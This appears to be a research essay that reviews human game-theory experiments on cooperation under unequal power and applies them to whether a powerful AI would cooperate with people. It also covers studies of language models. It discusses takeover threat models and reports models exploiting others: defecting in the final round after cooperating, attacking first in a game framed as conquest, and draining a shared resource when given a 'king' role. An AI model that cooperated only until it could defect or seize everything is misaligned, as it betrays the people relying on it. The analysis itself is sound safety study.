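Beginners hardly respond to the prospect of future rounds, but experienced players respond strongly. People seem to learn the logic of repeated games by playing several of them, including some that go badly. Humanity might get such practice with weak AI systems, but it could not start again after losing to a strong one.

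The theory also predicts fairly well where cooperation will fail. By the seventh game, 14 percent of subjects cooperated in the first round when mutual cooperation could not be an equilibrium, compared with 49 percent when it could. But about half of subjects defected even when mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium, and in some of these games nearly everyone did.

Part of the explanation is that players don't know what their partner will do. Suppose a player with a discount factor of δ = 0.9 is choosing between grim trigger and constant defection. If the partner plays grim trigger, grim trigger is worth 30 and constant defection 14. If the partner always defects, grim trigger is worth 9 and constant defection 10. Grim trigger is therefore the better choice if the chance that the partner also plays it is above about 6 percent. At δ = 0.6, that chance has to be above 50 percent, although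 mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates of cooperation only in games where players needed little confidence in their partners. In games where the chance had to be above 50 percent, players cooperated about as rarely as people who meet only once.

Cooperation also depends on how much a player loses by trusting a defector, though this loss doesn't appear in the grim trigger condition. Two games each had a 0.875 chance of another round and a similar temptation to defect, but a player who cooperated with a defector lost about ten times as much in the second game. In the first game 86 percent of subjects cooperated, and in the second only about a third did.

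This suggests that cooperation between humans and an AI could break down even when the folk theorems allow it. People who could lose everything if an AI betrayed them might reasonably refuse to cooperate first. An AI that did fairly well without humans would also need more confidence in them before cooperating. If mutual defection gave it 2.5 a round instead of 1, then at δ = 0.9 it would need a 50 percent chance that humans were cooperative, up from 6 percent. This goes beyond the data, because the subjects in these experiments had equal payoffs, but the calculation is the same for each player.

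### Unequal power to punish

Many experiments on punishment use a public goods game. Each member of a group receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter increases the pot and shares it out, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each member gains by keeping their own money. In a second stage, members can pay to reduce each other's earnings.

In *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010) gave one member of each group of four more power to punish than the other three. They compared four such arrangements with two in which everyone had equal power. A strong member might plausibly enforce cooperation alone, as the political scientist Robert Axelrod had suggested, or contribute little because the others had less power to punish.

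Groups with unequal power to punish were as cooperative and efficient as equal groups with the same average power. Strong members contributed about as much as weak ones but punished and earned more. However, nobody knew who had punished them, so weak members could not retaliate.

Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) let players retaliate in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*. At University College London, 120 people played 50 rounds in pairs, after being told only that a game would last between 20 and 100 rounds. Each player gained 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector gained 3 and the cooperator lost 2. After each round, players could pay 1 to punish their partner, who lost 1 if the punisher was weak and 4 if the punisher was strong. Players could also sit out a round, which cancelled it for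 both.

| Player | Partner | Cooperated | Punished a defector after cooperating | Sat out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 70% | 25% | 12% |
| Weak | Strong | 77% | 31% | 19% |
| Strong | Weak | 78% | 59% | 4% |
| Strong | Strong | 84% | 39% | 8% |

Strong and weak players both cooperated more when their partner was strong. Mixed pairs cooperated at a rate about midway between those of weak pairs and strong pairs, so inequality itself had little effect on total cooperation. Strong players often punished weak partners, but cooperated with them as much as the weak partners did.

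Punishment did not make anyone more cooperative. After defecting against a cooperative partner, weak players cooperated in the next round 35 percent of the time if the partner had punished them and 43 percent if not, a difference too small to be meaningful. When both players were strong, punishment greatly reduced cooperation, to 22 percent from 71 percent without it. The partner's own cooperation did help. Defectors switched to cooperating 48 percent of the time if their partner had just cooperated, compared with 10 percent if the partner had also defected.

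*Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2016) reports a second experiment with another 120 people, who could choose how much to cooperate. Weak players again cooperated more with strong partners than with weak ones, and again nobody cooperated more after a punishment. Bone and colleagues suggest that the threat alone may deter people even if carrying it out achieves nothing, which is how trigger strategies are supposed to work.

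The harshest punishment cost its victim only 24 pence in the first experiment and 12 pence in the second. In the second, a player who undercut a strong partner still finished the round ahead of that partner after being punished. Such mild punishments may explain why weak players sometimes retaliated against strong ones. Bone and colleagues compare the players with cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish. Male cleaner fish chase females that cheat, but the smaller females never punish or retaliate against the males, perhaps because a fight could kill them. People might likewise avoid punishing or retaliating against an AI that could kill them.

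The two sides in the first experiment were also more equal than the labels "weak" and "strong" suggest. Either player could guarantee itself 0 by sitting out, and neither could get more than 0 from mutual defection. The strong player could therefore punish more harshly but had no better outside option, so it needed the weak player's cooperation just as much. An AI that had learned to manage without human work would need humans' cooperation less than they needed its cooperation.

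Weak players may also submit more readily if they can't see how unequal the results are. Bone and colleagues describe an experiment by Nikiforakis, Oechssler and Shah in which senior workers suggested how much junior partners should contribute and could punish those who disobeyed. The juniors refused when they knew the seniors were exploiting them, but were more likely to comply when they didn't fully know what the seniors earned. People may likewise be unable to tell how much an AI gains from an arrangement, especially if they don't know its goals.

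Punishment can also work less well when some members have their own reasons to contribute. In *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, Reuben and Riedl studied groups in which some members gained by contributing regardless of what the others did. These groups were relatively bad at using punishment to raise everyone's contributions, partly because they directed less punishment at the worst free-riders. Similarly, if an AI would maintain a power grid for its own purposes, people or the AI might have less reason to insist that people do their share of the work.

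### Unequal wealth and productivity

A much richer player has more to keep by defecting and less to gain from a poorer partner's contributions. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, work out how much inequality cooperation can survive. Suppose two players put tokens into a common pot, where each token grows to 1.6, and they split the pot equally. Contributing a token costs a player 0.2 and gives the partner 0.8. Under a grim trigger, a richer player who stops contributing saves 0.2 on each of its own tokens in every round, but from the next round on loses 0.8 for each of the partner's tokens. If the richer player has A tokens a round and the poorer one B, the richer player keeps contributing when

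0.2A ≤ δ × 0.8B, or A/B ≤ 4δ.

At δ = 0.9, full cooperation is an equilibrium only if the richer player has at most 3.6 times as much as the poorer one, because beyond that ratio the poorer player has too little to withhold.

Differences in productivity change this limit. In one version of the game, the richer player has 36 tokens and the poorer one 12.

- If the richer player's tokens grow to 1.9 and the poorer one's to 1.3, the richer player saves only 1.8 a round by not contributing and later loses 7.8. It will cooperate if δ is at least about 0.23.
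- If the productivities are the other way round, the richer player saves 12.6 and later loses 11.4, so no amount of patience will make it contribute everything.

Hauser and colleagues tested these predictions with 436 people recruited online. Pairs played at least 20 rounds, and participants earned an average bonus of $1.70. Pairs in which the richer player was also more productive gained more than any other group, including pairs of equals. Cooperation quickly broke down when the richer player was less productive.

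*The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) confirmed this in person as part of a larger study with more than 1,600 participants. When the richer player was more productive, pairs contributed about 70 percent of their tokens, and both players gave everything in 43.5 percent of rounds. When the richer player was less productive, pairs contributed about 55 percent, and both players gave everything in 18.3 percent of rounds.

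This result offers limited reassurance about a powerful AI, which would probably be both richer and more productive than people. The game's rules divided the pot equally, so full cooperation raised the poorer player's payoff from 12 to 42 but the richer player's only from 36 to 42. An AI would face no such rule unless someone could enforce it. Even under these rules, at δ = 0.9, an AI with the higher productivity would do better to keep all its tokens once it had about twelve times as many as people.

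Wang and colleagues also studied a game in which both players received a fixed reward of 20 only if their combined contributions reached a threshold. Here unequal wealth made pairs less successful, whichever player was more productive, and groups of four had the same difficulty. Many groups contributed too much or too little in the early rounds. A richer player might think it fair for both to give the same amount, and a poorer one for both to give the same proportion of their wealth. In an earlier experiment, described in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *How does inequality affect cooperation and coordination?*, unequal players also began with mismatched expectations and took longer to coordinate.

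Some of the most important joint projects between humans and AI could work like this threshold game. For example, a defence against an engineered pandemic might be worth little unless nearly complete. The two sides would have to agree on how to divide the work fairly without a common scale for comparing their burdens. Repeated play may not help much. In the threshold games, players did not clearly contribute more after seeing their partner contribute more, and sometimes they contributed less.

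### Unequal power to leave

In Bone and colleagues' first experiment, players sat out about 11 percent of rounds. In the second, they sat out only about 3 percent, probably because a player could profit from a round even if the partner cooperated less. In both experiments, weak players with strong partners left most often, and players were more likely to leave after a partner punished them.

Leaving saved these players from further punishment but did not improve their partners' behaviour. Defectors seemed less likely to switch to cooperation after their partner sat out a round. People who withheld their work from an AI might likewise escape the worst treatment without getting better terms.

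In a 2016 experiment by Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, only one randomly chosen member of each group could replace another member after every ten rounds of a social dilemma. This generally increased cooperation, because the others wanted to keep their places. But almost half of those with this power became extortioners, who got their partners to cooperate while cooperating less themselves. They earned considerably more than people in the same position who did not extort.

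These results suggest that high rates of cooperation are a poor measure of how well a weaker party is doing. An observer who counted only how often group members cooperated would have thought the unequal groups were doing better than the equal ones. If an AI could replace its human workers one at a time, they might likewise work harder and more reliably for a shrinking share of the gains.

People resist extortion more when nobody can replace them. In a 2014 experiment by Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, people played against computer programs that were either extortionate or generous. The extortionate programs outscored every human opponent, but they earned less than the generous ones because people refused to cooperate fully with them.

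The two experiments differ in several ways, so the threat of replacement may not be the whole explanation. But the theory predicts a difference of this kind. A player who can't be replaced can keep resisting, and so lower the extortioner's payoff, for as long as the game lasts. If a replaceable player resists, someone more willing to submit may take their place, and the extortioner then loses very little.

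### Little power and none

In an ultimatum game, the recipient can veto the offer, which leaves both players with nothing. In a dictator game, the recipient has to take whatever the other player gives. Dictators typically give away 20 to 30 percent of the money, even though recipients can't punish them for keeping it all. In classroom data from MobLab, which provides economics games for teaching, students' first offers were about 10 percent higher when the recipient had a veto.

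The veto can also be partial. *From Ultimatum Bargaining to Dictatorship* (Güth and Huck, 1997) compared the ultimatum and dictator games with two others in which the recipient's refusal had different effects. Another method is to let a refusal shrink both shares by a set fraction. Suppose one player offers to keep 8 and give 2, and a refusal would destroy a tenth of each share. If the recipient refuses, the recipient loses 0.2 and the proposer loses 0.8, compared with 2 and 8 if a refusal destroyed everything.

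Güth and Kovács tested three strengths of veto and found that proposers feared a stronger veto more, but recipients cared only about having one, not about how strong it was. People negotiating with an AI could make the same mistake as the recipients if they valued a formal right to refuse without asking how much the AI would lose if they refused.

Handgraaf and colleagues (2008) found in *Less power or powerless?* that proposers offered less as the balance of power shifted towards them, but offered more again when recipients had no power at all. Proposers seem to have treated recipients with a little power as opponents in a negotiation, and felt responsible for those with none. Recipients did not expect the higher offers and preferred to have more power.

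Money alone can't explain the rise, because proposers who cared only about their own earnings would have given nothing to a recipient who couldn't refuse. The result is therefore evidence about human values, specifically the responsibility many people feel towards someone at their mercy. An AI might have similar values if its developers had succeeded in instilling them or if it had picked them up from human writing, but the argument for cooperation can't depend on that.

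A weak threat may be more dangerous to the weaker side than no threat when the stronger side has a conscience and the threat makes it think like a negotiator. But if an AI has no conscience, even a weak threat might be its only reason to offer people anything. Applying this experiment's result to every AI could therefore badly mislead people who are deciding how much power to give up. They would need to know which kind of AI they were dealing with before they gave up their last means of resisting it.

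### From students to AI systems

Unequal power did not consistently reduce cooperation. Total cooperation stayed about the same when players had unequal power to punish, and rose when only one player could replace their partner. Unequal wealth lowered it in most games, except where the richer player was also more productive and the pot grew steadily with each contribution. Power more often affected who gained from cooperation. Strong punishers in public goods games earned more than weak ones, and many people who could replace their partners exploited them, though many others did not. The strong players in Bone and colleagues' experiments cooperated as much as their weak partners.

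Part of this restraint probably comes from a shared sense of fairness. Wang and colleagues tried to separate fairness from self-interest by simulating players who learned from experience. In games where the pot grew steadily, simulated players who cared about fairness but could not respond to each other's behaviour contributed much less than real people did, so reciprocity was essential to reproducing real behaviour. But the simulations matched that behaviour best when the players also disliked contributing a larger or smaller share of their tokens than their partner did. An AI could reciprocate when that benefited it, yet not mind taking far more than its share.

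The small stakes could make these results misleading in either direction. People can easily be generous, or refuse an insulting offer, when only a few pence depend on it. With their food supply at stake, they might accept terms they would reject in a laboratory, and the strong might be less generous if being fair meant giving up more. But larger losses might make punishment work better than it did in Bone and colleagues' experiments.

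The experimenters also fixed each player's power at the start. A strong player could not use the gains from one round to become stronger in the next, and a weak player had no reason to fear that cooperating would make later rounds worse. This removed the commitment problem that could lead humans and an AI to fight. The players' power was temporary too. In Bone and colleagues' experiments everyone went home after about 90 minutes, and in Wang and colleagues' two-player games each subject played both roles.

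Above all, the strong players in these games could not win outright. Even if they could replace a particular partner, they had to keep dealing with somebody, and their earnings depended on how that person behaved. The students in McBride and Skaperdas's experiment could win permanently, but they chose only once and had equal chances of winning. An experiment closer to the case of advanced AI would let one player grow steadily stronger over many rounds of cooperation and take everything at any time.

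## Experiments with AI systems in repeated games

AI systems have played many thousands of repeated games, with each other and with people. A system that cooperates in them may be responding to the prospect of later rounds, as the repeated-game argument requires, or its developers may have trained it to cooperate whatever the rewards. The experiments can partly distinguish between these explanations.

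### Algorithms that learn from their payoffs

In 2018 Crandall and colleagues gave a learning algorithm a set of ready-made messages to send to its partner, such as proposals to cooperate. According to Anwar and Georgalos's *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), the messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation with people, to about the level that pairs of people reach.

A simpler program gives a cleaner test of incentives. In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024), 1,847 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas online, with payoffs of 120, 90, 40 and 0. Some played other people, some played an algorithm that copied earlier human players, and the rest played a reinforcement learner trained by trial and error to maximise its own payoff. Everyone knew which kind of opponent they had.

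With these payoffs, a grim trigger strategy can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 0.375. But if a player thinks the partner is just 50% likely to use the same strategy, it does better than constant defection only when the chance of another round is above about 0.58.

The reinforcement learner followed the higher threshold exactly, although nobody had taught it the theory. It always cooperated in the first round when the chance of another round was 0.85, and never did when it was 0.55 or 0.4. People's first-round cooperation also came closer to the theory when they played against it:

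| Opponent | Chance of another round 0.4 or 0.55 | Chance of another round 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 47% | 77% |
| Algorithm that copied people | 28% | 65% |
| Algorithm that maximised its payoff | 9% | 57% |

This is good evidence that an artificial agent can learn to cooperate because cooperation benefits it, and will stop when it doesn't. People were less reliable. At 0.85, they cooperated less with an algorithm that always cooperated in the first round than with each other, and they averaged 87 points while the algorithm averaged 56.

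### Language models and a random ending

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports the closest test of whether language models respond to the shadow of the future. The models played in prisoner's dilemma tournaments with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each match had a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of ending after every round. A tournament started with 24 players, made up of two copies each of ten standard strategies, such as grim trigger, and two copies each of two language models. After each of five phases, successful players gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them.

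Before every move, the prompt gave the model the rules, the payoffs, the chance of the match ending and the moves so far. It told the model to maximise its total score and to explain its reasoning before choosing. The table compares the models' cooperation rates with what a player could expect against a grim trigger.

| Chance of another round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
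|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 0.75 | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's cooperation fell slightly while cooperating was still worthwhile and collapsed once it wasn't. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when cooperating was least worthwhile, and it was eliminated by the third phase of that tournament. It once cooperated on the grounds that this "could foster trust", even though the same explanation mentioned the 75 percent chance of the match ending.

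Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents changed during the tournament, but this probably doesn't explain Gemini's collapse in cooperation. When matches are that short, about three-quarters of all moves are opening moves, and the models had no memory of earlier matches. Gemini was therefore mostly defecting against opponents it had no information about.

Older models responded less to the chance of another round. Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated in 63 percent of rounds when that chance was 0.9 and in 47 percent when it was 0.75, while GPT-3.5 stayed at about 80 percent. According to Anwar and Georgalos, Kasberger and colleagues also found in 2023 that the chance of another round had little effect on GPT-3.5's behavior.

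### A known last round

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues tested models from about 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. They told the models in the prompt that the game would last ten rounds. The payoffs were 10, 8, 5 and 0.

GPT-4 cooperated throughout with a partner that always cooperated. Against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated after that, GPT-4 defected in all nine remaining rounds and won by 90 points to 10. It defected from the start when the researchers told it in advance what the program would do, but began to cooperate again when they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes.

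More recent models differ widely in how often they cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt gave the number of rounds and labelled the options with arbitrary letters. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 48.4 percent and GPT-5 Nano 1.5 percent.

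The last round is the most revealing because defecting then cannot lose a player any future cooperation. People typically cooperate in 10 to 20 percent of last rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 percent of them across Affonso's ten-round cooperation games. Affonso suggests that the model treats cooperation as an end in itself, but acknowledges that it may not reason backwards from the last round. The model was selective, cooperating only 4.5 percent of the time after a partner had defected.

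Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first round, more than 54 percent of the time in each later round through the ninth, and never in the tenth. This is how a self-interested player should behave if it thinks its partner might be committed to cooperating until someone defects. A partner who saw only the first nine rounds would have little warning that Gemini would defect in the tenth.

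Cooperation also changed sharply between generations of models. It fell from 50 percent with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to 6 percent with GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8 percent with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent with Gemini 3 Flash. The game and its payoffs were the same, so the differences must come from the models. Affonso attributes them mainly to how each developer trains its systems.

### Attacks that end the game

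Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, studied a game that is closer to a takeover, because any attack permanently ended the game. In each round, every player chose to attack or do nothing. A player did best by attacking a peaceful opponent, second best when neither attacked, third best when both attacked, and worst by doing nothing while the opponent attacked. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Sonnet model from Anthropic and a Gemini model from Google each played 20 games under each set of rules.

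| Rules | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three players, unknown number of rounds | 81.3% |
| Two players, ten rounds announced in advance | 100% |

In two-player games with an unknown number of rounds and no messages, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first round. GPT-5 argued that attacking at least ruled out the worst result. When it could send messages, it sometimes proposed that each side announce any attack one round ahead, which would remove the fear of surprise. Sonnet never attacked in the two-player games of unknown length, but all its ten-round games ended in an attack.

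These results show that announcing the end of the game can destroy cooperation, but they don't show whether the models judged the value of winning correctly. The prompt ranked the possible outcomes without giving them numbers. Suppose they were worth 5, 3, 1 and 0, with 5 for victory and 3 for a round of peace. If an attacker gets 5 once and nothing afterwards, two rounds of peace are worth more. If victory brings 5 in every later round, attacking a peaceful opponent is better however long the peace would have lasted. The ranking alone doesn't determine which of these games the models were playing.

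How researchers present a game may also matter a great deal. In Affonso's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated in 59 percent of last rounds. If two such players had reached the tenth round of Chupilkin's game without attacking, about 35 percent of their games should have ended without an attack, but none did. The two experiments may have used different versions of Sonnet, but the gap could also have arisen because Chupilkin's game described the choice as an attack and ended once a player attacked.

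### Unequal power among models

There appears to be no published experiment in which one AI system has more power than its partner to punish, leave or eliminate the other. The closest is *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), in which one model has more power to take from a shared resource.

Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. In each round they decide how much to take, and what they leave doubles before the next round, up to $120. If they leave less than $12, the pool collapses. Each player earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains. In the equal-power version, no player can take more than $30 a round. In another version, three "peasants" have the same limit, while a "king" sees what they have taken and can then take everything left.

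Borah ran each version five times per model. With equal power, GPT-5, GPT-4o and o3 kept the pool going for all twelve rounds in every run. With a king, GPT-5 never did, and its pool lasted fewer than four rounds on average. o3 succeeded in two of its five runs, while GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash still succeeded in all five.

A king that empties the pool early also harms itself. If all four players take $15 a round, each earns 20 and the pool refills. A king that takes the $75 left by the peasants earns 25 once and nothing afterwards. In the surviving runs that Borah describes for GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the last round, when it had no further use for the pool and took a large share.

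In a separate test, the six models that Borah examined most closely nearly always recognised that sustainable use would pay more over several rounds, yet several still let the pool collapse when one of them was king. The argument for cooperation assumes that a sufficiently intelligent system will recognise the benefits and therefore cooperate, but these models often failed to act on the benefits they recognised. More capable models might not make this mistake. The experiment also provides little evidence about deterrence, because the peasants could not punish the king or leave.

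Some models may also be poor at punishing. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested models of several sizes in a game where players contribute tokens to a group. The option to pay to punish each other raised people's final-round contributions by about twelve tokens, but slightly lowered the models' contributions at every size. Models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters tended to punish the players who had contributed most, which gives players no reason to cooperate. At every size, being punished in one round had almost no effect on how much a model punished others in the next.

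### People with a language model as partner

Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas each. Most played against GPT-5.2 and knew that their partner was an AI. Each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, well above the 35 percent needed for a grim trigger strategy to sustain cooperation with these payoffs.

| Partner and communication | Rounds in which people cooperated |
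|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 85% |

When players could chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, though this gap was no longer statistically clear in the last three games. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of roughly 90% or more of its games. When cooperation broke down in games without chat, the human had almost always defected first. GPT-5.2 then usually retaliated, often until the game ended.

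When people could chat with their partner before every round, they seem to have been less guarded with the AI than with each other. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40 percent of those with an AI partner cooperated unconditionally, compared with 15 percent of those with a human partner. These estimates are uncertain because few games contained a defection, so there was little evidence of how people would respond to one. If the estimates are right, a friendly AI could lead people to drop the threat of retaliation that is supposed to keep it cooperative.

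Players nearly always kept their promises to cooperate, but carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. That could be enough to deter small breaches but not very profitable ones, as is also the case when people only sometimes notice breaches.

The experiment never varied the chance of another round, so it can't show whether GPT-5.2 cooperated because more rounds might follow or would have cooperated anyway.

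### Incentives, instructions and training

Models are trained on a great deal of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, but Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that random endings and unfamiliar opponents made memorised answers of little use in their tournaments. Their argument holds for particular moves, but textbooks also teach the general rule that players should defect when the future hardly matters. A model that recalls this rule and applies it correctly is still responding to incentives, though it is less clear that it would do so in a real negotiation that didn't resemble a textbook exercise. A model might also defect in a game, as people bluff at poker, but be unwilling to cheat a real partner.

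The payoffs are a more serious difficulty. Blonski and colleagues trained their algorithm on its payoffs, so the payoffs directly shaped its behaviour. Points in a prompt are not known to give a language model anything it wants. Payne and Alloui-Cros told their models to maximise their scores, so Gemini was following an instruction when it defected. Its behaviour shows that a model can work out when cooperation serves a goal it has been given. A misaligned AI could use the same skill for its own goals, but the experiment doesn't show what those goals would be or how patiently the AI would pursue them.

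Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation in last rounds is better evidence of a trained disposition, or of a failure to think ahead, than of a response to incentives. A reliable disposition to cooperate could protect people even from an AI they could no longer punish. But that protection would come from the AI's values, and the changes between generations show that this disposition can weaken or disappear when developers train a new model.

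None of these experiments includes models as recent as Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tested after the July incident. A more informative experiment would include such models and hide the game inside ordinary work. For example, an agent might depend on a partner for computing time over a long series of tasks. Researchers could vary how long the agent expects the partnership to last, and then how easily it could take the computing time for itself.
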